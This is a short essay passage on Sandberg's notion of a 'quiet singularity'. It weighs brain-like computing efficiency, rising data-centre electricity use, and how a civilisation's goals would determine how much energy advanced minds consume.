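In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg considers the possibility that advanced thought needs very little energy, and calls the result a quiet singularity. This could happen with reversible or quantum hardware, or if the important thinking involves handling a few high-level symbols instead of enormous amounts of data.

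The human brain shows that intelligence can run on little power. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 160 gigawatts, about three times the average power of the world's data centres in 2025 and less than 1 per cent of humanity's total energy use. If machines became as efficient as brains, an AI population a thousand times as large as humanity would use 160 terawatts. It would not need extreme cold, long waits or reversible circuits, and its heat would warm the Earth by about a tenth of a degree.

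Recent experience suggests that efficiency alone will not keep energy use low. Data centres have kept using more electricity even though each AI task needs less energy, because people find more for AI to do. This fits Sandberg's guess that intelligence will use whatever resources it can get.

Whether a singularity is quiet would therefore depend on what people and machines want. Proving a theorem or designing a medicine takes a limited amount of thought, so a more efficient machine can do it with less energy. But a civilisation that wants as many happy minds as possible can always use more energy. Better efficiency makes each joule more valuable to it and gives it more reason to collect energy. It might run cold and slow and still take apart every star within reach.
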